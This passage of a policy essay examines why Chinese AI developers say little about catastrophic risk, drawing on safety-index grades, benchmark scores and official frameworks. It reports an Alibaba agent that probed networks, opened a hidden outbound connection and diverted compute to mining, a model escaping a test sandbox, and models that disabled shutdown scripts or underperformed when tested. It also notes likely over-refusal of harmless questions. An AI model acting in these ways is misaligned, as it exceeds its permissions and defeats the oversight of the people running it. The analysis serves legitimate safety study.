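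Power seeking is the hardest row for any developer to fill. GLM-5 ran a simulated vending-machine business for a year and finished with $4,432, which Zhipu presents as evidence of long-term planning. The model was told to make money in a simulation, so this is not seeking power "unduly", as the signatories put it. Even the entry for Claude Opus 4.7 would rest on broad tests for misalignment, such as whether the model can carry out a hidden task without a monitor noticing. For the other four rows, American developers have published tests that match the red lines more closely.

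### A dangerous capability as a selling point

The only cell not marked "absent" comes from CyberGym, which has 1,507 tasks that each require the model to reproduce a known vulnerability. GLM-5 scored 43.2%, up from 23.5% for its predecessor, GLM-4.7. In Zhipu's table, Claude Opus 4.5 leads with 50.6%, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 has 41.3%, Gemini 3 Pro has 39.9% and DeepSeek-V3.2 has 17.3%. Zhipu lists these scores among its coding results, next to bug-fixing tests, and describes GLM-5 as "second only to Claude Opus 4.5".

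The Beijing red line on cyberattacks concerns systems that can carry out seriously damaging attacks on their own. Reproducing a known flaw is only one step in such an attack, so GLM-5's score of 43.2% doesn't show that it crossed the line. Zhipu would have needed other tests to find out how much more of an attack the model could carry out.

According to the institute's summary, Anthropic also tested Claude Opus 4.7 on CyberGym, along with 35 hacking puzzles and an exercise in which the model tried to turn Firefox crashes into working attacks. The UK's AI Security Institute separately tested the model on a simulated attack on a company's network. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.7 was about as capable at hacking as Opus 4.6, and disclosed that it had experimented during training with ways to limit these abilities. Zhipu described the near-doubling of its CyberGym score in one generation as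 "a significant improvement".

Zhipu has a reasonable defence. Programmers need to find vulnerabilities to repair them, so a company that sells a coding model has a legitimate reason to advertise this skill. Publishing the score also helps outsiders. A reader concerned with the red lines can learn more about cyberattacks from the GLM-5 report than the index could find for V4 or Qwen 3.5 Max.

But a shortage of money or specialists can't explain why Zhipu wrote nothing about misuse. It had already run the benchmark and had competing models' results for comparison, so a paragraph on what the score might mean for an attacker would have taken almost no extra work. Discussing misuse mattered more for GLM-5 than for Opus 4.7 because Zhipu published the weights and, according to the institute, did so without tamper-resistant safeguards. Anyone who downloads the model can train away its refusals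 and keep its skill at finding flaws.

The GLM-5 report most likely treats CyberGym as one more coding benchmark, because reports of this kind mainly list results that show how good the model is. That fits the role account, but it also fits the belief account, since people who had never thought of the model as dangerous would have written the same sentence. The signatures of Zhipu's leaders show that they had thought about dangerous AI in general, but not what they thought of GLM-5.

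### The AI Safety Index

In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts graded the companies on evidence the institute had collected by 3 June. They used fixed standards for each letter grade, and the institute averaged the results without weighting the indicators. The panel included Zeng Yi, who signed the Beijing red lines, and Stuart Russell, who helped start the dialogues. The index therefore partly reflects the views of the scientists whose statements are compared here. Individual grades are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether Zeng graded Chinese companies more harshly or more leniently than his colleagues did.

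The table gives three of the six domain grades and the overall score, on a scale where the top grade is worth 4.3.

| Company | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Current harms | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D- | 1.32 |
| Zhipu | F | D- | C- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba | F | D- | C- | 0.87 |
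| xAI | D- | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | F | F | 0.33 |

All three Chinese companies received an F in risk assessment, which means that the reviewers saw no credible assessment. France's Mistral also received an F in this area and scored lower overall than any of the three. Zhipu and DeepSeek had done slightly better overall in the previous edition, with a D each.

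None of the three Chinese companies had published a safety framework by the index's cutoff, while all five American companies had. Zhipu and Alibaba scored slightly above an F in that domain because reviewers gave them some credit for their dedicated safety teams.

The Chinese companies fell behind on four of the six risk assessment indicators, and none of the nine companies, including the American ones, met the other two. No company had published an independent review of its safety evaluations or run a human uplift trial on the model in the index, which compares how well people perform a dangerous task with and without the model's help. The Chinese companies reported no dangerous-capability evaluations and so no methods for drawing out a model's hidden abilities. The institute also found no programme at these companies that paid outsiders for reporting flaws, and no sign of outside testing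 before release. Zhipu said in its response to the institute's survey that it had commissioned no such testing.

The institute also warned its reviewers about comparing companies across legal systems. It told them that the scarcity of voluntary commitments in China "may at least in part reflect differences in regulatory expectations" and gave them a summary of the relevant Chinese rules for each domain.

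The warning doesn't seem to have helped the companies much. In its summary, the institute attributes their ratings largely to the Chinese regulatory environment rather than to their safety leadership. It also reports the criticism that leaving the extreme risks to government guidance is "complete passivity". A company that follows the state's lead thus gets some credit for obeying the rules but loses some for not going beyond them. This seems a reasonable way to measure how much the public can learn about a model's dangers, but a much less reasonable way to measure whether the company's managers care about them.

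### What the companies document elsewhere

The Chinese companies do better on current harms, where the evidence comes mainly from outside tests of how models behave. Zhipu and Alibaba each received a C- in this domain, ahead of Meta and xAI. On Stanford University's HELM Safety benchmark, which covers violence, fraud, discrimination and similar harms, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max preview scored 0.98 out of 1, the highest of the eight models with results. On AIR-Bench, a set of 5,694 requests that break laws or company policies, GLM-5.1 scored highest, at 0.94. DeepSeek's V4-Pro scored lower, with 0.80 on HELM Safety and 0.78 on AIR-Bench, but was well ahead of Mistral's model on both.

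To get these results, Zhipu and Alibaba must have put considerable work into training their models to refuse harmful requests, though the main text of the GLM-5 report contains nothing about it. The institute tested GLM-5.1, a slightly later model. Some of Zhipu's score may reflect excessive caution, since GLM-5.1 did badly on a test that penalises models for refusing harmless questions. Even so, someone who read only the main text of the report would underestimate Zhipu's work on ordinary safety.

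Chinese companies also do more than most to identify AI-generated material. The institute credits all three with marking text as AI-written, which a national standard requires. Of the other six companies, only Google DeepMind has a working system for marking text.

These results can't replace tests of catastrophic risk. A benchmark from the Center for AI Safety uses expert-level virology questions that specialists think a model should refuse because the answers could help someone misuse a virus. Lower scores are better, so a score near 100 presumably means that a model answered almost every question. DeepSeek's V4-Pro scored 100, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max preview 99.5 and Zhipu's GLM-5.1 98.4. The Alibaba and Zhipu models had the best scores on general refusals, but they seem to have refused hardly any of the questions most relevant to a pandemic.

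Some American models did badly too. Gemini 3.1 Pro also scored 99.5 and GPT-5.5 scored 84, compared with 42.3 for Claude Opus 4.7. The benchmark measures willingness rather than ability, and a willing model poses little danger if its advice on viruses is poor. But Google and OpenAI published separate tests of how much their models could help with biological weapons, while DeepSeek and Alibaba published none and Zhipu gave no details of its safety evaluations.

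The companies describe some of their work on serious risks in documents that customers are unlikely to read. The index reproduces survey answers about emergency preparations that are probably Zhipu's. They appear beside Alibaba's entry, but Alibaba didn't return the survey, and the institute elsewhere praises Zhipu for its "incident-response infrastructure". According to these answers, the company could return a model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours, had tested this in the past year, and had held at least one live emergency drill. It also had a written plan for AI safety incidents, with a named commander and a duty roster, and round-the-clock arrangements for contacting government agencies about risks such as biological threats or cyberattacks.

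Nobody outside the company has checked these answers. If they are accurate and came from Zhipu, the company had prepared to call officials about a biological or cyber emergency, though its model report mentioned neither possibility. People who saw no serious risk would have had little reason to make such arrangements unless an official had told them to. The answers are better evidence for the role account than the model report is, because they show the same company writing about the subject when somebody asked.

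Alibaba's most revealing disclosure is in a research paper about a system for training AI agents. During a routine training run, an agent called ROME, a fairly small model with 30 billion parameters, began probing Alibaba's internal networks without being told to. It also opened a hidden connection from one of the company's cloud machines to an outside address and diverted some of the computing power meant for its training to mining cryptocurrency. The company's firewall flagged suspicious traffic, which the researchers then linked to particular training episodes. The index's reviewers said Alibaba had "properly addressed" the incident.

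Nothing in the table's Chinese model reports comes closer to the Beijing red line on power seeking than an incident Alibaba disclosed. An AI system took computing resources it had not been given and opened a route out of the network where it was running. Because this was an accident rather than a planned test, and Alibaba stopped it, it provides little evidence about whether a stronger model could escape control. But the company chose to publish an embarrassing example of the behaviour that worries the scientists. DeepSeek made a smaller disclosure by including a safety evaluation with the version of its R1 paper published in *Nature* in 2025.

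Chinese AI companies do sometimes write about dangerous behaviour in their systems. The published documentation of V4 and Qwen 3.5 Max contains nothing about it, and GLM-5's developer published a relevant score without discussing the risk. But researchers at Alibaba, which develops Qwen, have publicly reported that one of their agents broke the rules.

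## The view that people in China see the risk differently

On this view, catastrophic risk is mainly a preoccupation of people in Britain and the United States. Chinese institutions also worry about AI, but their first concerns are problems such as political instability, leaked data and foreign hackers. A Chinese company writing a model report has no reason to mention engineered pandemics or runaway AI, because neither its managers nor its readers expect either to happen. If this is right, DeepSeek and Alibaba leave these risks out of their documents because they aren't worried about them.

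### How Chinese institutions rank the dangers

The best evidence for this view is a November 2025 report on AI safety by CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank. Concordia AI describes the report in its newsletter, AI Safety in China. CAICT proposed ranking risks by how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and how mature the technology is. Severe and likely risks that already appear in current systems get high priority. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries get medium priority because they are likely but do limited harm. Loss of control over AI with human-level abilities gets medium-to-low priority because CAICT thought the harm would be very severe but was unlikely in the near term.

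CAICT therefore ranked chatbots that leak information above loss of human control, though it also asked for long-term monitoring and technical preparation. Someone could accept its timing estimate and still reject the ranking, since a severe enough harm may deserve early work even if it is unlikely. The people who signed the Shanghai statement four months earlier, including two CAICT staff members, disagreed about the timing as well, because they treated the danger as already present.

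The report containing the ranking had four authors, who ChinAI notes came from CAICT, an AI industry alliance, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security. Other officials had different priorities. The report omits chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, which surprised Concordia AI because CAICT's head had warned about them in July. Three days after the report appeared, the Chinese government published a white paper on arms control that described the risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals as increasingly prominent.

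CAICT's priorities matter to companies because it also tests their models. Its researchers observed that foreign evaluations tend to focus on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. According to ChinAI, the first version of CAICT's own safety benchmark, in April 2024, covered a model's "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", but the update for early 2025 gave results only for hallucination, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact. A company guided by these published results would have seen little official interest in power seeking.

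Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, put the dangers in a similar order in an essay of 13 September 2026. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) reports that his main concern was that deepfakes, influence operations and "cognitive warfare" could ruin social stability, that his second was that AI could make it much easier to steal sensitive information, and that he did not mention human extinction. He also wrote that advanced American models, such as Anthropic's Mythos, could pose serious risks to China's critical infrastructure, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). An attack on infrastructure could be catastrophic, but a Chinese company can't reduce the danger from American models by testing its own models.

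Some people who build Chinese models worry most about who will own very powerful AI. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to match his own specialist programming within a year. Liu fears that a few companies will keep the best systems for a tiny minority, and he particularly does not want Anthropic to control them. He thinks everyone should have cheap, open access to the most advanced AI. The scientists who met in London, by contrast, wanted some open-weight releases delayed. One employee's post is poor evidence of what DeepSeek's managers think, but Liu clearly takes very powerful AI seriously.

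### Suspicion of foreign warnings

In September 2026 the *New York Times* reported that many people in China were sceptical of warnings about an AI catastrophe. The Straits Times republished the article, by Lily Kuo, as *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026). It begins with Silicon Valley's fear of an AI that nobody can stop. Kuo suggests that the response in Beijing could simply be to pull the plug, black out the internet and detain whoever was responsible.

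Newtalk's *紐時：中國對AI末日論存疑 認為是發展國家的強大力量* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of the article, links this view to the pandemic, when the authorities locked down whole cities and tracked the movements of hundreds of millions of people. Many people in China therefore find it almost inconceivable that the Communist Party could lose control of a technology. Afra Wang, who writes about Chinese technology from Silicon Valley, asked how anyone could convince a party with so much control over society that an AI running on a computer is frightening.

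This confidence is a reason to expect the state could stop a rogue system inside China. It is less reassuring about misuse, because an internet blackout would come too late once someone has learned from a model how to make a pathogen. Officials in Beijing also can't shut down copies of a Chinese open-weight model running in other countries.

The article's second reason for scepticism is that people in China see the warnings as a pretext for holding the country back. State media had made this argument for months. In June, Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) criticised Anthropic for advising Washington to slow China's AI development. The dispute grew when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on 12 September calling for slower development of the most advanced AI. The state-backed *Global Times* called it a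 "Cold War playbook", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI as ‘Cold War’ tactic* (2026). China's foreign ministry accused Amodei of fearmongering, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026).

Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) counted 12 mentions of China in Amodei's essay and quoted his hope that his proposals would "widen America's lead significantly" over the next three to five years. Someone in China could share all of Amodei's fears about losing control of AI and still object to that goal.

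The paper's other coverage suggests that it objected more to the slowdown than to the idea of the risk. Two days before the essay appeared, a *Global Times* report relayed a warning by three Anthropic researchers that out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade. Cowhig (2026) translates part of the report in *2026*, and that part describes the researchers' concerns as "chilling" and does not ridicule them. The commentary attacking Amodei even argued that shutting China out of global AI innovation would markedly increase the risk of losing control of AI, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Çin, yapay zeka gelişimini yavaşlatma önerisini "Soğuk Savaş taktiği" görüyor*. That argument would make little sense to readers who thought the danger was imaginary.

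State media's reaction is therefore weak evidence that people in China dismiss the risk. It is better evidence that a Chinese company would have had to be careful when raising the subject, since a warning about catastrophe could sound like support for Anthropic. DeepSeek still published its risk policy less than three months later.

### Whether the ranking explains the reports

The V4 and GLM-5 reports contain little or nothing about content security, even though it is near the top of this list and both DeepSeek and Zhipu work on it. A topic's absence from these reports is therefore weak evidence of a company's priorities, and leaving out biological weapons doesn't show that either company is indifferent to them.

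The ranking is better at explaining how the models behave. Alibaba's and Zhipu's models did very well on general tests of refusal but seem to have refused hardly any dangerous virology questions. One would expect this from developers who trained their models thoroughly against the harms Chinese regulators emphasise and gave much less attention to pandemics. We can't tell from this whether the developers chose those priorities themselves or took them from the regulators.

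### The argument that Chinese models are not dangerous yet

In a milder version of the belief account, the risk is real but Chinese models are too weak to pose it. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, suggested this in September 2026. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) quotes his remarks from a Reuters report. Xu wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the "type of risk" that American companies were debating. He said Chinese developers might need to speed up to reach a level where they could "also feel the risks", though he acknowledged the need for balance. Huawei sells AI chips, so it would benefit from faster development.

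If Xu's version is right and Chinese companies say nothing about dangerous capabilities because their models are weak, they should start reporting on these capabilities as the models acquire them, even if nobody asks. If the broader belief account is right and the companies don't believe in the risk at all, stronger models should make no difference. On the role account, the report on even a very capable model could leave out dangerous capabilities if nobody asked about them. Zhipu's GLM-5.3, described in a later section, is a test of the first prediction.

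Xu's explanation was more convincing in 2024 than in 2026. By DeepSeek's own estimate, V4 was only months behind the frontier. CAICT had also found reasons for concern about cyberattacks. In November 2025, it published the full results of its tests of 15 Chinese coding models, rating nine medium risk and two high risk. In one set of tests, people without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. This risk is far from catastrophic, but Chinese developers could already "feel" it. In August 2026, according to Reuters, Moonshot's Kimi K3 bypassed a closed test environment of the UK's AI Security Institute.

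A developer usually has to test a model to find out that it is below a dangerous level, as OpenAI did when it tested GPT-5.5 for self-improvement. If Chinese models were too weak to be dangerous, their developers could test them and report reassuring results, but the reports for V4 and GLM-5 contain none. A company might skip the tests if its model were obviously too weak, but that is hard to believe of a model a few months behind the frontier.

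### Loss of control in official Chinese texts

Chinese authorities' own publications also conflict with the idea that catastrophic risk is a foreign concern. TC260, a national committee that writes cybersecurity standards, has issued an AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet and AI regulator. All three editions describe AI escaping human control.

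TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists 26 risks. The last is that future systems might acquire outside resources, copy themselves, become self-aware, seek power and attempt "to seize control from humans". The framework classifies this as an ethical risk and lists it after discrimination and disruption of the traditional social order. Six months earlier, scientists meeting in Beijing had included self-replication and power seeking among their red lines for AI.

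They also warned that AI could greatly reduce the skill needed to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and advised keeping sensitive data on these subjects out of training. Another recommendation was to "properly disclose" the capacities and safety risks of AI products. A developer that followed this advice in its model reports would have had to write about safety risks.

The second edition, from September 2025, contains more on both dangers. According to Reuters, its drafters described a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in AI's intelligence, after which it might replicate itself and seek power. They also added a principle on preventing loss of control. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes a new warning that terrorists could learn about weapons of mass destruction from AI systems. For extreme situations, the drafters proposed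 "circuit breakers and one-click control". Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that the new edition had brought existential risks into policy.

The drafters' acknowledgements list Alibaba and Huawei among the contributors. Alibaba had therefore probably come across the subject before it released Qwen 3.5 Max with no published tests for catastrophic risk, though its leaders may not have read the document or agreed with all of it.

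TC260 published the third edition, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), on 14 September 2026, the same day that the foreign ministry responded to Amodei. The framework treats some of this behaviour as a present problem. Its preface says that AI is already showing a self-accelerating trend, as models learn and improve themselves, and that whether its development could outrun human foresight and control "needs attention and vigilance" (需要予以关注和警惕).

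Models that break rules to complete a task now appear in the first group of risks, alongside hallucination. The drafters warn that such models may take permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive testers or hide their real abilities. They cite industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, deliberately underperformed when they detected a test, or broke out of isolation into real outside systems. The Shanghai signatories had written something close to this a year earlier. The drafters also use the term "catastrophic risks" (灾难性风险) and call for research into shared norms for dealing with them.

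The third edition is also franker about open-weight models than the companies that release them tend to be. It notes that users may be able to remove or weaken the safety mechanisms of open-source models, and that developers cannot update every copy. It still describes promoting innovation and development as the "first priority" (第一要务).

Xi Jinping had taken up the subject by then, saying at the World AI Conference in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control", as Reuters reported. The third edition's principle on preventing loss of control uses almost the same words. This was a change from November 2025, when Concordia AI saw little political attention to frontier risks at the World Internet Conference, which the Cyberspace Administration organises. Experts there had published a report mentioning threats to human survival, but the official summaries of the main sessions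 barely mentioned AI.

### Whether the texts bind companies

None of the three editions legally requires a company to test for catastrophic risk or publish the results. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the first as a "toolbox" rather than a new law, and Sheehan and Singer say the second is not binding. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, said on state television that the third is not compulsory, but he called it a yardstick that regulators can use to measure companies (杭州网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). Companies therefore have a reason to pay attention to it.

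Any checks under the new framework may also happen out of public view. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun, whose research institute helped draft the framework, describes a system that combines companies' own assessments, third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. He does not mention publishing the results, so a company could do everything Li describes and still release a model report that doesn't mention catastrophic risk.

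Xi's remark is a political signal with no specific instruction to developers. The most specific official text is the guidelines for AI agents that the Cyberspace Administration and other bodies issued in May 2026. According to Reuters, they require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and list "operational loss of control" as a security risk. These requirements cover how agents behave in use, and Reuters mentions no requirement to publish tests of dangerous capabilities.

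Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn its framework into binding standards much faster than the United States has done with similar guidance. Within a year of the framework's first edition, China had put into effect standards for labelling AI-generated content. Ten days after the second edition, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading AI risks. Labelling came before risk grading, which fits the belief account's description of Chinese priorities.

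The frameworks are more likely to be mainly for Chinese readers than for foreign ones, because the earlier editions led to Chinese standards work. Thorbecke disagrees about the English version of the third edition, which he thinks was clearly aimed at Western audiences. Sheehan and Singer considered that possibility for the second edition, which also had an official English version, and concluded that its main audience was domestic. China had released it during its own Cybersecurity Week, a week before meetings at the United Nations where it presented a different AI initiative. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that the third edition came out at the same domestic event.

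### How much of the belief account survives

Catastrophic AI risk is a concern within China as well as abroad. Senior Chinese scientists have signed warnings about it, a standards committee under the country's main AI regulator has described it three times, and Xi has publicly called for keeping AI under human control.

Chinese officials acknowledge the risk but have generally put other dangers first, and they seem more confident than many Western researchers that the state can keep AI under control. In Sheehan and Singer's view, the Party's fear of AI escaping human control is also a fear of AI escaping the Party's control. Officials who see the problem that way may trust police powers and an off switch more than a published evaluation.

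The belief account could still be true of the leaders of particular companies. The signatures and official texts are almost no evidence of what the heads of DeepSeek or Alibaba believe, because they signed none of the first four dialogue statements and did not write the frameworks. Zhang Peng of Zhipu is an exception because he signed in his own name. The others could privately regard catastrophic risk as remote or exaggerated, whatever scientists and regulators have written. If so, the disagreement is within China's elite rather than between China and the West.

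## The view that China's AI elite is divided

On the view that China's AI elite is divided, the scientists' warnings and the companies' silence are consistent because they come from different people. Andrew Yao and his co-signatories think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and have said so publicly. The people who run model companies think advanced AI will go well, or that it won't become powerful enough to do that much harm, so they leave the subject out of their reports.

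People might plausibly sort themselves this way. Someone who thinks very powerful AI could kill millions has a reason to stay at a university, while someone who founds a company to build it is probably an optimist. Dario Amodei is a reason to be cautious about this explanation, though, because he runs one of the leading American developers and is also among the best-known people warning about the technology.

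If the account is right, company leaders should sound less worried than scientists when they speak for themselves. People's opinions should also stay the same when they move between a university and a company, and companies with worried leaders should publish more about catastrophic risk than other companies.

### What company leaders have said

The record is thin for everyone in the table below, and for some of them it consists of a single occasion.

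| Leader | Closest thing to a statement on catastrophic risk | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang Peng (Zhipu) | Signed the Beijing red lines in March 2024 and the call to ban superintelligence in October 2025 | Concerned, but in other people's words |
| Tang Jie (Zhipu) | Signed the Venice statement in September 2024 and has spoken of work on "superalignment" | Concerned, with little detail |
| Kai-Fu Lee (01.AI) | Supported a minimum level of company spending or staffing for safety by May 2024 | Concerned enough to accept a cost |
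| Yang Zhilin (Moonshot AI) | Said in January 2026 that fear must not halt progress | Closest to dismissive, from one paraphrased remark |
| Liang Wenfeng (DeepSeek) | Did not mention the dangers in a long investor meeting in May 2026 | Silent on that occasion |
| Leaders of Alibaba and Baidu | Evidence from staff and company papers only | Unknown |

Zhang Peng has signed the strongest texts of anyone in the table, but his signatures don't show how likely he thinks a catastrophe is. He talks more freely about the business. In Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO*, for example, he discusses whether computing power, data or algorithms are limiting AI's progress.

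Tang Jie has said a little more. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) reports that he was pursuing "superalignment", which he described as making sure that AI shares human values and can reflect on its own conduct. Zhipu had published no research on it by then. In January 2026 Tang spoke at a Beijing summit that Tsinghua and Zhipu co-hosted. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* includes a translation of his talk. He said computers' advantages in memory, programming and search might add up to a "superintelligence" that exceeds people in certain areas. He also thought self-awareness in models was possible and "worth exploring". He doesn't mention any danger in the translated talk, though the editors cut about half of the event's transcript.

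Yang Zhilin, Moonshot's founder, spoke at the same summit. According to ChinaTalk's summary, he quoted a conversation with Kimi, his company's model, about why people should keep developing artificial general intelligence (AGI). The answer was that giving up AGI would mean giving up the upper bound of human civilisation, and that fear must not halt progress. Someone who thought the danger was real could still make this argument against stopping, but it suggests that Yang had heard the warnings and was not persuaded to stop.

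The best evidence for the divided-elite account comes from Liang Wenfeng. He spoke to investors for nearly four hours on 20 May 2026, according to OODA Loop's *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng Breaks His Silence*, and a record of the meeting leaked in July. *Revisiting Liang Wenfeng's Four-Hour Transcript From a 2030 Vantage Point* (Wu, 2026) gives an annotated English version based on a transcript from the Chinese outlet Tencent Tech. Liang described AI development as a ladder whose latest rungs were step-by-step reasoning and then agents. He thought the next would be continuous learning, in which a model keeps learning on the job as an employee does. After that, he said, a model "can develop its own next version", and then the version after that. He expected this process to be gradual.

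The first Beijing red line concerns this kind of self-improvement, but Liang presented it to investors as the step after next. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* says that the dangers of AGI "never come up" in the conversation, and suggests that Liang may be less worried than others about the consequences of a race.

Liang didn't expect the public to hear him, so the omission is hard to explain as caution in front of officials or journalists. According to ChinaTalk, he told the investors that DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips", which is more awkward to admit than a worry about safety. He was also reportedly so angry about the leak that he paused a funding round.

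But he was speaking to potential investors. They asked most often about training models on Chinese chips, and a founder who is raising billions of yuan has little reason to volunteer that his product might get out of control. The transcript also calls for some caution because Wu explicitly does not verify that the meeting took place, although according to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*, the state-owned outlet Yicai reported on it.

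Six months earlier, in November 2025, Liang's colleague Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, had sounded more worried at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. According to Geopolitechs' *China's "Hangzhou Six Young Dragons" Share the Stage* (2025), he forecast that people and AI would enjoy a "honeymoon period" for three to five years. Within ten years, AI would start to replace workers, and companies should act as "whistle-blowers" about which jobs were at risk. Within twenty, AI could destabilise the social order, and companies would have to become "guardians" of human safety.

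Chen also said that AI could become an independent subject of intelligence and surpass people. Most arguments about loss of control rely on that premise, but the harm he predicted was mass unemployment. That forecast was still risky to make in public. Thorbecke (2025), in *DeepSeek Is Warning of a Jobpocalypse*, wrote that it encroached on a topic that Beijing had "spent years trying to bury". So at least one person at DeepSeek was willing to say uncomfortable things about AI.

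The evidence on Alibaba and Baidu comes from staff below the top leadership, so it doesn't show what the leaders think. At the January summit Lin Junyang, then the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, said that meeting delivery requirements used up most of his team's computing power, while American companies could put a huge share of theirs into next-generation research. He was explaining why Chinese researchers take fewer risks, but a team in that position would also struggle to find computing power for safety tests. Concordia AI reports that Alibaba and Tencent each published a paper in the winter of 2023–24 that explored the risks of the most advanced models in some depth. In April 2024 Baidu's security team wrote an article on red-teaming, the practice of attacking a model to find its weaknesses. The article was mainly about content security, but it also described how OpenAI had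 tested GPT-4 for biological misuse. Staff at Alibaba and Baidu therefore knew the subject well by 2024.

### Scientists and founders on how much to spend

Concordia AI reports that Kai-Fu Lee, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), all wanted companies to set aside a minimum share of money or staff for safety. The shares they named ranged from 10% to 20%.

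Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhang Hongjiang had also signed the Beijing statement, in which the scientists asked for at least a third. Individually, the two asked for about half as much, roughly what Lee, the founder of a model company, was asking for. The joint statements may therefore make the scientists seem to disagree with company leaders more than they do. Ni Xingjun, a senior vice president at the payments company Ant Group, claimed in December 2023 that nearly 20% of the technical staff on its large models already worked on ethics, though outsiders cannot easily check this and "ethics" may be defined broadly.

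Interviews from September 2026 also show no clear split. Lin (2026) spoke with Chinese engineers and AI safety specialists for *China hat keine Zeit für KI-Panik*, after Amodei's call for a slowdown. Both groups told her that they knew about the existential risks but regarded loss of control, for now, as a specifically American problem. They were far more interested in catching up with American models. If the elite were divided, the safety specialists should have been noticeably more worried than the engineers. Lin doesn't say how many people she interviewed, so this evidence is only suggestive.

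Huawei's Eric Xu gave a reason to see catastrophic AI risk as an American problem, saying that American companies have enormous computing power and may therefore notice risks that Chinese companies can't yet see (Hong Kong Economic Journal, *AI危機丨華為*, 2026). Lin reports that many people in the industry share his view that Chinese models may still be too weak to be dangerous, which would delay the danger rather than rule it out.

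### Academics who doubt the warnings

Chinese scientists are also divided. At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December 2026, several senior academics rejected the American calls for a slowdown. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI. Faisal (2026), in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, also quotes him opposing "restrictions that hinder AI development simply because of one concern or another".

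Gao does not seem to dismiss the risk. In 2023 he wrote two articles for Communist Party newspapers in which, according to Concordia AI, he noted that AGI could lead to the "extinction of humanity" and called for AI to be safe, controllable and aligned with human values. Kanchwala (2026), in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, reports that Gao also made an exception in Hong Kong: he would restrict systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. This exception overlaps with the Beijing red line on self-improvement. Gao may have changed his mind about how likely extinction is, or he may still believe what he wrote in 2023 but think that a general slowdown is the wrong remedy.

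Gong Ke, who heads a national institute for AI strategy, argued more broadly at the same forum that evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI, rather than powerful people with vested interests. He pointed out that civil aviation has strict safety rules and still innovates. In his view, AI is an engineering system that people build, so they should be able to manage it as they manage aircraft. He also wanted companies to be required to report incidents.

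The aviation comparison supports the companies less than it first seems to. A manufacturer has to prove that a new airliner is safe before it carries passengers, which is close to what the Beijing signatories asked of AI developers. Regulators can demand that proof because engineers understand fairly well how an aircraft will behave. Xue Lan, who moderated the session, doubted that developers understand AI as well, warning that they may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they have set. If he is right, incident reports would come too late to prevent the worst cases.

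Zhu Youping, a researcher at the government's State Information Center, is suspicious of how safety rules affect competition. The Hong Kong China News Agency's *美三巨頭齊喊AI刹車，是真怕出事還是怕別人上車？* (2026) reports his view that "safety" changes its nature once it becomes a condition for entering the industry. The article adds that Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can afford to comply, while small teams and open-source projects can't, so the rules would protect the large companies. But Zhu also thinks that as chatbots give way to agents that act on their own, occasional accidents could become frequent and systemic.

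The article also recommends open-weight models as an alternative, saying they are transparent because anyone can inspect them. Open weights let outsiders run their own tests, which is valuable when a company publishes no test results. But nobody can yet tell from a model's weights what it will do in a new situation.

Other academics accept some dangers and reject others. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* follows three of them over several years. Zhang Bo, one of the founders of AI research in China, said in 2022 that people had expected to lose control of machines only when the machines' intelligence approached ours, but had "already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". He meant that neural networks are unreliable and hard to explain. He dismissed the risk that people would misuse AI to make weapons, and thought deepfake fraud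 was more serious. A person with those priorities could sign a statement about control yet see no need to test a model's knowledge of pathogens. He said this before ChatGPT was released, so he may think differently now.

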